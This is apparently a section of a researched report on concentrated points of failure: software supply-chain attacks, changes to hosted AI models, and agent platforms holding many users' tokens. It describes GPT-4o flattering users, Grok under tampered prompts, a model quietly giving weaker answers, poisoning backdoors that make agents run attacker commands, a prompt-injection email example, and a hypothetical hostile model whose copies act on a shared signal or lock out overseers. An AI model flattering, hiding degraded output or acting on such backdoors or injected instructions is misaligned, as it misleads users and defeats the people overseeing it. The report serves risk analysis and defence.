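*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used XZ Utils. That number indicates how far the backdoor might eventually have spread, but is a poor measure of how many machines had it. Freund wrote that the affected versions had reached few Linux distributions, mostly in pre-releases. Lins and colleagues knew of no evidence that anyone had used the backdoor, and Arasaratnam, Pursell and colleagues considered the motive unknown in *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094*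 (2024).

The attack took more than two years and considerable skill, and it failed because of a half-second delay. But much of the effort went into winning the trust of one overworked volunteer, and many companies with large security budgets depended on his project.

### The CrowdStrike accident

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for intrusions on its customers' machines. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a serious error can crash the machine. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new settings that described suspicious behaviour. CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these settings referred to a 21st value, but the program that read them had only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to read the missing value.

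CrowdStrike withdrew the settings after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then they had affected 8.5 million devices. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) notes that this was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but that many of the affected businesses run critical services. The number of online Windows machines running Falcon did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July.

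CrowdStrike released new versions of Falcon in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But it sent settings updates to everyone at once so that the software could respond quickly to new threats. The accident shows how quickly an attacker who seized the settings channel might have reached the same machines.

The CrowdStrike outage is stronger evidence that a captor could have stopped the machines than that they could have controlled them. CrowdStrike says the flaw let its Falcon program read memory beyond the end of a list but not write to it, and that outside experts reviewed this finding. A captor could therefore have used the flaw to stop the machines. They might also have been able to write valid settings that made Falcon ignore an intrusion. To run their own code, they would probably have needed to capture the releases of Falcon itself, which spread more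 slowly.

### Worms and stolen accounts

Attacks on public registries often start with a developer's account. The Japanese technology site @IT reports that in autumn 2025 attackers put malicious code in 18 major npm packages, which together had more than two billion downloads a week. A worm called Shai-Hulud, which appeared in September 2025, automates this kind of attack. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm steals credentials from their machine. If any of these allow publishing, it can release infected versions of the developer's own packages and spread to other developers who install them. *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (Underhill, 2026) traces malware in hundreds of packages to one compromised account on the code-hosting site GitHub.

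In October 2026 the worm appeared in a package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. The malicious code ran outside those environments, on the developer's own machine, as soon as they installed the package. *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that researchers detected the malicious code about 11 minutes after it was published. At the package's average of 12,000 downloads a week, about 13 copies would have been downloaded by then.

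Removing infected releases quickly matters because a worm grows only if each release captures, on average, more than one new publisher. Suppose one download in 20 (an invented figure) gives the worm control of another equally popular package. At 1.2 downloads a minute, a release would need to stay up for about 17 minutes to capture one publisher. If the registry removes each release after 11 minutes, the outbreak will tend to die out. If each stays up for an hour, it captures three or four publishers, and each of those leads to three or four more. For a package with a hundred times as many downloads, the registry would have only about ten seconds to remove the release before it captured a publisher.

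The worm also helped its operators keep what they had stolen. If a developer cancelled a stolen GitHub token, the malware could in some cases run code designed to wipe the developer's home folder. Researchers therefore advise removing the malware before cancelling the tokens.

Three other attacks in spring 2026 hit tools that developers had particular reason to trust. In late March, attackers compromised Trivy, a free program that checks software for known security flaws, and @IT reports that the same group then attacked LiteLLM, a library for connecting programs to AI models. A security scanner is useful to attackers because developers often run it inside their build systems, where it may be able to read secret keys. Attackers also took over the account of a developer of axios, a widely used package for sending requests over the web. A malicious version of axios could affect both the developers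 who install it and the users of programs that include it.

In April 2026, attackers also sent more than 500 malicious change requests to GitHub projects in an automated attempt to collect developers' credentials. @IT concludes that attackers now mainly target developers' permissions rather than software flaws. This favours attackers who can make many attempts with little effort, since they need only one developer with the right permissions to make a mistake.

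### Microsoft's agent framework

On 17 November 2026, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python package for building AI agents. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malicious code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework, and that the framework kept working normally. The code collected passwords and keys and requested new tokens from cloud services, though nobody has confirmed that any service issued one.

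TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) gives the figures needed to estimate how many copies went out. The package has about 6,900 downloads a day, or 287 an hour, and PyPI blocked the first malicious version after 31 minutes. The expected number of downloads is

287 × 31/60 ≈ 148,

or roughly 150. The second version appeared two minutes later and stayed up for about eight minutes, which adds another 38 or so.

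The number of affected machines could be lower or higher than the number of downloads. It could be lower because one build system may download the same package many times a day, and many projects specify an exact version, so they wouldn't have received the new one. It could be higher because a company that keeps its own copies of packages may download a version once and install it on hundreds of machines.

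The package has more than 190,000 downloads a month, so quick removal prevented most of the possible exposure. But even 150 copies could lead to a much larger seizure if one reached the build system of a company with many customers. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder told Help Net Security that a build system able to request new cloud tokens "is itself a credential", so replacing stored passwords isn't enough. Blocking a malicious release also doesn't necessarily stop the attacker from publishing another, as the second version showed. The security firms that analysed the attack did not explain how the attacker got publishing rights.

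The table compares the cases for which there are figures.

| Case | Possible reach | Time from release to discovery or removal | Use of the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | nearly 18,000 customers | about 8 months | spying on about 100 customers |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | mostly pre-release Linux systems | just under 5 weeks | none known |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million devices | 78 minutes | none (accident) |
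| Tensorlake package, October 2026 | about 13 copies | 11 minutes | attempted theft of credentials |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | about 190 copies | 31 and 8 minutes | attempted theft of credentials |

Researchers found the two registry attacks within minutes, partly because anyone can download and inspect a new public package. Outsiders had much less chance to examine SolarWinds' build system. But the table can't include attacks that nobody has found. Lins and colleagues think the security community should assume that other attacks as sophisticated as the one on XZ are under way, including against closed-source software.

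### Defences and their limits

The Update Framework is a free design for update systems that aims to limit the damage when an attacker steals a key or captures a server. It gives different keys different jobs, and puts expiry dates on lists of current releases, so that someone who captures the server can't offer an old, flawed version indefinitely. It also supports threshold signing, in which machines accept a release only if enough of the authorised people have signed it, for example three out of five. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing each key, and the thefts are independent, the chance of getting at least three is

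(10 × 0.05³ × 0.95²) + (5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95) + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 860, compared with 1 in 20 for a single key.

Threshold signing might have stopped the agent-framework attack if the attacker had only one person's permissions. It could have stopped the SolarWinds attack only if the signers had checked the software independently before signing it. If they had all approved whatever the build system produced, the intruders wouldn't have needed any of their keys.

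A build is reproducible if anyone who starts with the same source code gets exactly the same files, so several people can build an update separately and check that the results match. This would probably have exposed the altered Orion updates, since the stored source code was clean. SolarWinds has since started building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results, so an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. Its customers still have to trust the company to do this properly, because they can't build the software without the source code.

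Reproducible builds don't help if the source is compromised. Lins and colleagues point out that anyone who built XZ Utils from the malicious release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. One remedy is to build directly from the public source code. However, of roughly 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on, the researchers found only 10 that used an archive generated automatically from the public code.

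*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes isolating the stages of a build so that each can use only the files it needs. The XZ attack took code from test files while compiling the program, which isolation would have prevented. An attacker could still put malicious code in the main source files, but reviewers would be more likely to notice it there.

A public log of releases is a list that anyone can inspect and that its operator can't secretly alter. If machines refuse updates that aren't in the log, someone with a stolen key has to list a forged release publicly, where the real publisher can see it. The log would also make it harder for a supplier or government to secretly send one customer a special version. It helps only if somebody is watching it, and even then a forged release may reach many machines before anyone reacts.

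*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* argues that public logs and review by several people would have made an attack like the one on XZ much harder. The review might well have helped, but the log probably wouldn't have, because Jia Tan was a genuine maintainer who published the release openly, so the entry would have looked normal.

The simplest defence is to wait before installing new versions. A one-day delay would have avoided the Tensorlake and agent-framework attacks. It would also have avoided the CrowdStrike crash, but CrowdStrike only let customers control the timing of settings updates afterwards. A 30-day delay would have been a few days too short for XZ, and no practical delay would have been long enough for SolarWinds. Waiting also works less well if everyone does it. Security companies can scan a new package without anyone else installing it, but Freund found the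 XZ backdoor because it was already running on systems he used.

Paulsen recommends that companies install packages only from an internal collection of approved versions, which makes a delay easy to enforce. Whoever controls that collection decides what all the company's developers install. A delay also leaves known security flaws open for longer, so most companies will need a way to approve urgent fixes quickly. An attacker could try to get a malicious release approved by presenting it as an urgent fix.

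## Shared models and model updates

A company usually can't delay a change to a hosted AI model the way it can delay installing a new software package, because the model runs on machines that its developer owns or rents. When the developer changes the model, customers get the new behaviour with their next request.

### What shapes a hosted model's answers

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Developers first set them through pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection, much of it from the public web. Post-training then makes the model a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. OpenAI trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more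 likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, in just under a year.

The system prompt is written instructions that a product's operator puts before every user's message. A router decides which model answers a request, and filters check requests and answers for prohibited content. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how smaller AI systems check requests to Claude Fable 5 for potentially harmful cybersecurity content. When they block a request, the user gets a notice and a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic released only to a few trusted partners. Anyone who controls the filters can therefore turn one product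 into something close to the other without changing the weights.

New weights affect everyone who uses the model, including companies that build their own products on it, but a new system prompt affects only one product. The software company that serves the hospital group writes its own system prompt for sorting referral letters, so editing ChatGPT's prompt wouldn't change the order of the letters, but replacing the model's weights might. Some developers let these customers choose a dated version of a model and keep using it for months. That protects them from ordinary updates but not from a captor, because they can't inspect the weights behind the version's name.

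Some developers also publish their weights for anyone to download. A downloaded model stays the same until its holder replaces it, and the holder can check that the file hasn't changed. Someone who seized the developer's systems couldn't alter copies people had already downloaded. But the developer couldn't repair those copies either, and could only ask holders to download a new version.

### Altered models in use

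On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began moving ChatGPT's users to a new version of GPT-4o, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, though not all of them necessarily used the new version. In its early assessment, OpenAI partly blamed a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

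OpenAI's tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released it anyway. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread complaints from users. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

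The two Grok incidents began with the instructions given to the chatbot. xAI's Grok answers questions publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, someone made an unauthorised change to the system prompt used for Grok on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok then brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions, such as how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Users posted examples. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours.

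xAI acknowledged the next day that someone had circumvented its review of prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add further checks and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team. A co-founder had already blamed a rogue employee for an unapproved prompt change in February.

At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, an update to the code around Grok brought back old instructions. xAI blamed lines that told Grok not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks, sometimes unprompted. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. xAI says it saw the replies on the morning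 of 8 July and began investigating at once. The replies had drawn wide condemnation by that evening, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

Publishing the system prompt didn't let outsiders foresee Grok's offensive posts. The programmer Simon Willison found that one of the lines xAI blamed had never appeared in its published prompts, which xAI updated by hand. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had told Grok over the 4 July weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. That instruction was a warning sign, and it did appear in the published version.

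Operators took much longer to find less obvious changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made Claude Code, its tool for programmers, perform worse. Anthropic announced one of them to users, a cut in how long the model reasoned by default. The other two were a bug that made the model repeatedly lose its earlier reasoning and a new instruction in the system prompt to be brief. Anthropic's internal tests missed the problems at first, and users' complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that Claude had become more likely to edit code before studying it.

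| Change | Where it was made | Time in effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | weights | about 5 days | users' complaints and internal monitoring |
| Grok, May 2025 | system prompt | a few hours | users' posts |
| Grok, July 2025 | old instructions restored by a code update | 16 hours | xAI's own observation and public outcry |
| Claude Code, March 2026 | default reasoning effort | 34 days | announced, then users' complaints |
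| Claude Code, March 2026 | bug in handling earlier reasoning | 15 days | users' complaints |
| Claude Code, April 2026 | system prompt | 4 days | wider tests during the investigation |

The May edit to Grok is the closest of these to a seizure, since one unauthorised change altered the bot's answers to unrelated questions. But it was clumsy, whereas someone who seized a model and wanted to stay hidden would alter only a few answers. A restriction in Fable 5 shows that a developer's systems can be that selective.

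When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it had designed the model to give weaker answers to some requests about building frontier AI systems, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that critics found the restriction in a paragraph of the 319-page document Anthropic published with the model. They objected within hours, and Anthropic agreed to make the restriction visible.

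Without that paragraph, users might have needed a long time to find the restriction. If 3 requests in 10,000 are affected, a customer who checks 1,000 random answers has a 26% chance of seeing at least one affected answer. For a 95% chance, the customer would have to check about 10,000, and would still have to recognise the weaker answer. Someone who tested requests on the right subject would find the restriction much sooner, so a captor could keep it secret only if nobody guessed which subject to test.

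### Behaviour planted in training

All of these changes passed through the developer's own systems. An outsider might instead plant a backdoor in the model through public text that the developer later collects for pretraining. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether an attacker must control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, as earlier studies had assumed (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). If so, attacks would become impractical as models grew. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase.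 With 100 documents the backdoor didn't work, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 word-pieces, the units in which models read text. The largest models trained on 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%.

Writing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and triggering it lets an attacker stop a model's answers but not steer them. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier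 model leak data, because the largest model Souly and colleagues tested was much smaller.

Souly and colleagues did plant a behaviour more useful to an attacker at a later stage of training, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. However, an outsider would find this data harder to reach, because developers usually select it privately.

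Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more complex behaviour would survive later training. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for three small models, then trained each on only clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. For each test request containing the trigger, they gave the agent 32 attempts and counted a success if it issued the attacker's command at least once. The largest model, with 4 billion weights, did so for 92.7% of requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller ones. A rarer kind of trigger worked for only 10.5% of requests on the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never issued the command and did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

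This is much stronger evidence that a backdoor could let an attacker steer an agent, but the attack took far more poisoned text. A share of 0.1% came to 100 million word-pieces, about 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. At 0.0005%, close to the amount in the earlier study, the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero. Success rose with size among these three models, but frontier models are far larger, and nobody has shown how many documents it would take to plant a harmful backdoor in one of them.

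A backdoor would reach every copy of the model, and the attacker wouldn't need an account at the developer. An employee who could edit the training data might plant one more easily. Restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, wouldn't necessarily remove it, because versions that differ only in post-training share their pretraining. Switching suppliers might not help either, if the new supplier had collected the same poisoned text.

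### When the hostile system is already in use

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a misaligned model wouldn't have to use a backdoor or a stolen password if its customers had already given it the access it needed. The essay represents only its author's views. MIRI mainly works to persuade humanity to stop developing AI before it becomes too powerful to control.

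Giving AI systems access to tools and data has benefits. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI system to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Customers choose the best model they can afford and switch when a better one appears. A model powerful enough to threaten humanity would therefore probably already be running much of the economy.

Competition discourages firms from supervising AI. For example, two investment firms might have equally good AI systems for trading. One studies every recommendation before acting, while the other follows them without checking and can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day. If the AI is reliably better than human traders, the second firm earns much more.

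By the time people became alarmed about an AI system, they would already depend on it, which would make it hard to agree on a shutdown. In 1931 the US government considered cutting the country's electricity for two minutes in memory of Thomas Edison, but after protests it settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The more an AI system improves, the more people would lose by shutting it down. If a hospital saves 200 lives a week with AI and saved 100 without it, removing the AI would mean letting 100 more patients die each week. On this view, people are likely to hand over control willingly and miss the chance to take it back.

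The essay does not address how an AI system would come to have hostile goals. Its argument about competition is persuasive even if blindly trusting AI is less profitable in the long run. Suppose a firm that checks its AI earns 6 a year, while one that doesn't earns 10 but has a 5% yearly chance of losing 100. The careful firm averages 6 a year and the careless firm 5. But the careless firm has a 60% chance of going ten years without a loss, and by then its rivals may have copied it or closed.

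The assumption that one model will dominate is weaker. The author accepts that the market might remain divided among several models, and about half of Ramp's customers that pay for AI pay both leading developers. Customers of a single developer may also use different models, and the problems in Claude Code affected three. Developers also sometimes limit the release of their most capable version, as with Mythos 5. Still, a model wouldn't need most of the market if it held the right position. One that managed a large cloud provider's control plane, for example, could reach customers who had never chosen it.

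### Do copies act alike?

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they share tendencies. GPT-4o flattered very different people, and Grok raised the same subject with people whether they asked about television or baseball. But a copy's answer also depends on its instructions, its task and usually some deliberate randomness. The 92.7% in Hu and colleagues' experiment could arise even if each attempt succeeded only about 8% of the time, so the variation could be large.

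How much this variation protects people depends on what a hostile model is trying to do. Suppose a plan needs one copy at each of ten companies to act together, and each copy independently acts with probability 0.5. The plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time. If each copy acts with probability 0.9, it succeeds about 35% of the time. A plan that needs only one copy is much easier. Among a million copies, 100 would act on average even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting.

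Those 100 copies could also expose the plan, since their owners might notice and warn everyone else. A hostile model would avoid this if its copies waited for a signal they could all see, such as a date or a news event. They wouldn't have to communicate, but they would all have to interpret the signal the same way. The Grok and GPT-4o incidents show that copies can shift in the same direction at once. They are much weaker evidence that copies could carry out a plan, because the copies' actions didn't have to fit together.

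### Switching off and permissions

One event in 2026 counts against the essay's claim that advanced AI has nothing like an off switch. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It didn't make Fable 5 generally available again until 1 July.

Anthropic could withdraw the models because it hosted them and was willing to obey. The withdrawal was also easier because customers had had only three days to come to depend on the models, and other Claude models were still available. Withdrawing all of a large developer's models after years of use would be much harder, and nobody has tried it. No developer could withdraw copies of model weights that people had downloaded.

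The remaining assumption is that models hold broad permissions. The essay points out that developers routinely let them write and run code, often with little human oversight. Many other uses require narrower permissions. The hospital's model can only put referral letters in order, so a hostile version could hurt patients by delaying urgent ones, but it couldn't open the hospital's bank account or remove its administrators. Thousands of copies with such narrow permissions could do great harm and still have almost no power to keep control once people noticed. An agent that manages a company's cloud accounts might be able to lock out the people who would switch it off. A hostile model with a few customers who grant that kind of access could therefore be more dangerous than one with millions of users who only read its answers.

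## AI agent platforms that hold many users' permissions

An AI agent that sorts email or pays bills needs permission to use other services. Many agents get it through a platform that keeps permissions for thousands of customers. Someone who took control of the platform might be able to act in every account those customers had connected.

### How an agent gets its permissions

Suppose an employee of the software company that serves the hospital group wants an agent to handle complaints, which arrive in her Gmail account. She clicks a button on the agent platform, which sends her browser to Google. Google asks her to log in and shows the access the platform is requesting, such as permission to read or send her mail. If she agrees, Google gives the platform an access token, which typically works for about an hour, and a refresh token, which lasts much longer and lets the platform get new access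 tokens. This procedure follows OAuth, a widely used standard. The employee has now delegated a permission, or made a grant, and the platform can act in her account without her password, even while she is asleep.

She may connect her files, code and payment service in the same way. Some services issue an API key instead, a secret that usually works until someone cancels it.

A connector is software that turns an agent's request into one that a particular service accepts. Composio sells connectors to companies that build agents. *Two questions every security review asks us* (O'Leary, 2026) gives the company's account of how it handles a request. The platform identifies the customer and user, checks the request against the customer's rules and refreshes the user's token if necessary. A temporary container then decrypts the token, sends the request to a service such as Gmail and returns the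 result. The agent never receives the token, so a misleading message can't trick the agent into revealing it.

This design gathers tokens in one place, which protects them from the agents. Composio's *Packaged proof* claims more than a million connected accounts, and the company stores and refreshes the access grant for each one. The platform may also hold customers' data, since Composio's logs by default keep the full contents of requests and responses for up to a year.

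### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with wide permissions that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. In the standard example, a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run, has permission to write to a folder that also contains billing records. A user who can't open that folder tells the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the records. Nobody has broken a password or a permission check. The compiler is allowed to write there, and nothing indicates that the user isn't.

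AI agents are prone to misusing their permissions because they read text from strangers and may take it for instructions, a weakness known as prompt injection. An attacker with only an email address could send a software company a complaint followed by a request to attach the customer list to the reply. If the company's agent can read its files and send mail, and it follows the request, the file and mail services will each receive a valid token and a request for a permitted action.

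A connector platform could itself become a confused deputy on a larger scale, because it holds every customer's tokens and has to pick the right one for each request. If an agent could choose the token by naming a user, a misled agent might act in a stranger's account. O'Leary explains that Composio prevents this by having the customer's application name the user when a session starts and not letting the model change that choice.

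### Fifty thousand grants in one store

If 10,000 firms each connect the same five services to one AI agent platform, the platform holds 50,000 grants of access. Someone who seized the platform could get all of them without having to break into 10,000 firms or all five services.

Cutting a token's life from 30 days to one hour reduces the time a thief can use it by a factor of 720. This can greatly hinder an intruder who wants to use many stolen tokens. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports a case in which an attacker's AI agent took five minutes to go from searching for leaked secrets to stealing data. At five minutes per grant, one agent could use 8,640 grants in 30 days, so six agents could use all 50,000. In one hour, an agent could use only 12, so the intruder would need about 4,200 agents working at once. An hour is still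 enough time for an intruder who wants only one valuable account.

Making access tokens expire sooner doesn't help if an intruder can request new ones. An intruder who copies the refresh tokens, along with any password the platform needs to use them, can replace each access token as it expires. One who controls the platform's servers can let the platform request the replacements. Help Net Security reports that after the attack on Microsoft's agent framework, the security firm StepSecurity warned that replacing stored secrets wouldn't cancel tokens already issued.

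### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft that helps businesses find and handle potential customers. Many of its users had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, so Drift held tokens for their Salesforce accounts.

Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). They then got into Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruders got into the GitHub account.

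*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's account of the attack, reports that the intruders exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts from about 8 to 18 August. They searched it for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. A permission to read sales records could therefore give the intruders access to a company's cloud account if staff had ever pasted a key into a support case. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce.

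Eight days later Google confirmed that the intruders had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connector and used them to read mail in a very small number of accounts. They couldn't read other accounts at the same companies, because the tokens covered only the accounts that users had connected.

Google analyst Austin Larsen told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 organisations that the theft might have affected. The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by September. The larger figure better measures what the intruders could reach, but it doesn't show how many organisations lost anything valuable.

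### Later thefts from connected services

Attackers used the same route again ten months later. Poireault (2026), in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms*, reports that a breach of Klue, a business intelligence platform, affected at least five cybersecurity firms through its connection to Salesforce. The firms' security expertise didn't protect them because Klue held their tokens.

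A company can be exposed without being a customer. In April 2026 the web-hosting company Vercel disclosed an intrusion that began at Context.ai, the maker of an AI office tool. Context.ai said in a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel (2026) explains that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then decrypted settings that Vercel hadn't classed as sensitive. Someone claiming responsibility offered the stolen data for $2 million.

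Composio's own breach came a month later. Composio (2026) says that the attacker tried many AI-generated attacks until one gave access to an internal agent that monitored Composio's systems and reported faulty connectors. The attacker used this agent to reach the systems that repair connectors automatically, and eventually ran code in the environment where Composio carries out agents' requests. The monitoring agent seems to have been a kind of confused deputy, with a route to far more power than its job suggests.

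The attacker took tokens for 5,001 GitHub connections and about 40 others. Composio puts the total at 0.3% of active connections, which implies about 1.7 million active connections overall. A temporary store that the attacker could probably read also contained 5,241 of the API keys customers use to access Composio. The bulletin described the investigation as unfinished, so these are minimum figures.

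The attacker also used some Composio employees' Gmail tokens to get into other internal systems that sent login links by email. Permission to read a person's email can therefore be enough to log in as that person elsewhere.

Some of the people affected may never have heard of Composio. Hyperagent told users of its agent product in *Composio Security Incident* (2026) that the breach had exposed a small number of its customers' GitHub tokens. Hatz AI announced in *Composio Tool Deprecation* that it had switched off its Composio connectors as a precaution. Mintlify also stopped using Composio connectors.

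Composio revoked tokens across about 100 kinds of connector and deleted all older API keys, which cut off customers who hadn't replaced theirs in time. But it couldn't revoke most of the API keys that users had given it for other services, so those users had to cancel the keys themselves. Deleting a connection on the platform doesn't necessarily cancel its token either. O'Leary says Composio asks the outside service to revoke the token only if the customer chooses that option.

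In October 2026 an intruder stole permissions to use AI models from OpenCode, which makes an agent for programmers. The company has a service that stores a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google so that individual members needn't handle them. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that the intruder got into an old system that the company was retiring, and that the breach affected 1.4% of the service's users. Some users reported unauthorised charges of between hundreds of dollars and more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). OpenCode thinks the purpose was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model.

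### Malicious code in a gateway and a plugin

LiteLLM is a gateway to hundreds of AI models. Companies can run it on their own machines, which may then hold cloud credentials and keys for several model suppliers. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions that searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame the earlier compromise of the Trivy security scanner. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy without specifying a version, and the scanner could read the long-lived credentials used to publish releases. The company behind LiteLLM has since begun replacing those credentials with short-lived ones.

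LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) puts the gap between upload and quarantine at about three hours. LiteLLM does not say how many victims there were. Its hosted service was not affected, and neither was its official ready-to-run image, because the image specified exact versions of the packages it used.

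The attackers in this case sent code to the machines where customers kept their own keys, rather than stealing the keys from a central store. They had to rely on each customer to install the code. Spreading keys over many machines therefore helps much less when all those machines accept updates from one publisher.

The September 2026 attack on MemTensor worked in a similar way. Its MemOS software gives agents a memory of earlier conversations, and a plugin adds this to OpenClaw, a free AI agent. SC Media, citing the security firm Socket, reports that an attacker published three malicious versions of the plugin and one of a related Python package. The plugin's malicious code ran when OpenClaw's gateway started, and again whenever a user's prompt triggered a memory lookup. It searched for credentials to services including GitHub, AWS, Slack and the payment company Stripe, and exposed users'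 prompts to the attacker. Socket also saw signs that it could use stolen logins to publish infected packages. SC Media gives no figure for victims or losses, but Socket advised users to assume that any machine that had loaded a malicious version was compromised.

### Limiting what an agent can do

If an employee connects Gmail to an agent platform and allows the platform only to read her mail, Google will refuse to send any for it, even if someone has captured the platform. If she allows both reading and sending but tells the platform that a particular agent mustn't send mail, the rule will still stop that agent if it is misled. But someone who has captured the platform could ignore the rule, because the platform enforces it and Google doesn't know about it.

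Composio's limits are mostly of the second kind. According to O'Leary, an administrator sets the most that any agent in the organisation may do, and each session gets only part of that. A session for answering complaints could read mail but not delete it, whatever instructions a message contained. However, someone has to predict what each task needs, and the agent stops when they guess wrong. Staff who are tired of such interruptions may well grant every permission at once.

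Seemant Sehgal of the security firm BreachLock told Global Security Mag that customers should set spending limits with the model provider, so that a thief who stole the keys from a tool like OpenCode couldn't run up unlimited charges. But a limit set too low would stop the customer's own agents in a busy week.

A company can also require a person to approve consequential actions, such as payments or deletions. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving everything would take 100 minutes a day, while approving only the ten most serious actions would take five. But approvers make mistakes. If they reject 90% of harmful requests, an attacker who submits ten different requests has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of getting at least one approved. O'Leary says customers have to build the approval step into their own agents, so someone who stole the tokens would bypass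 it.

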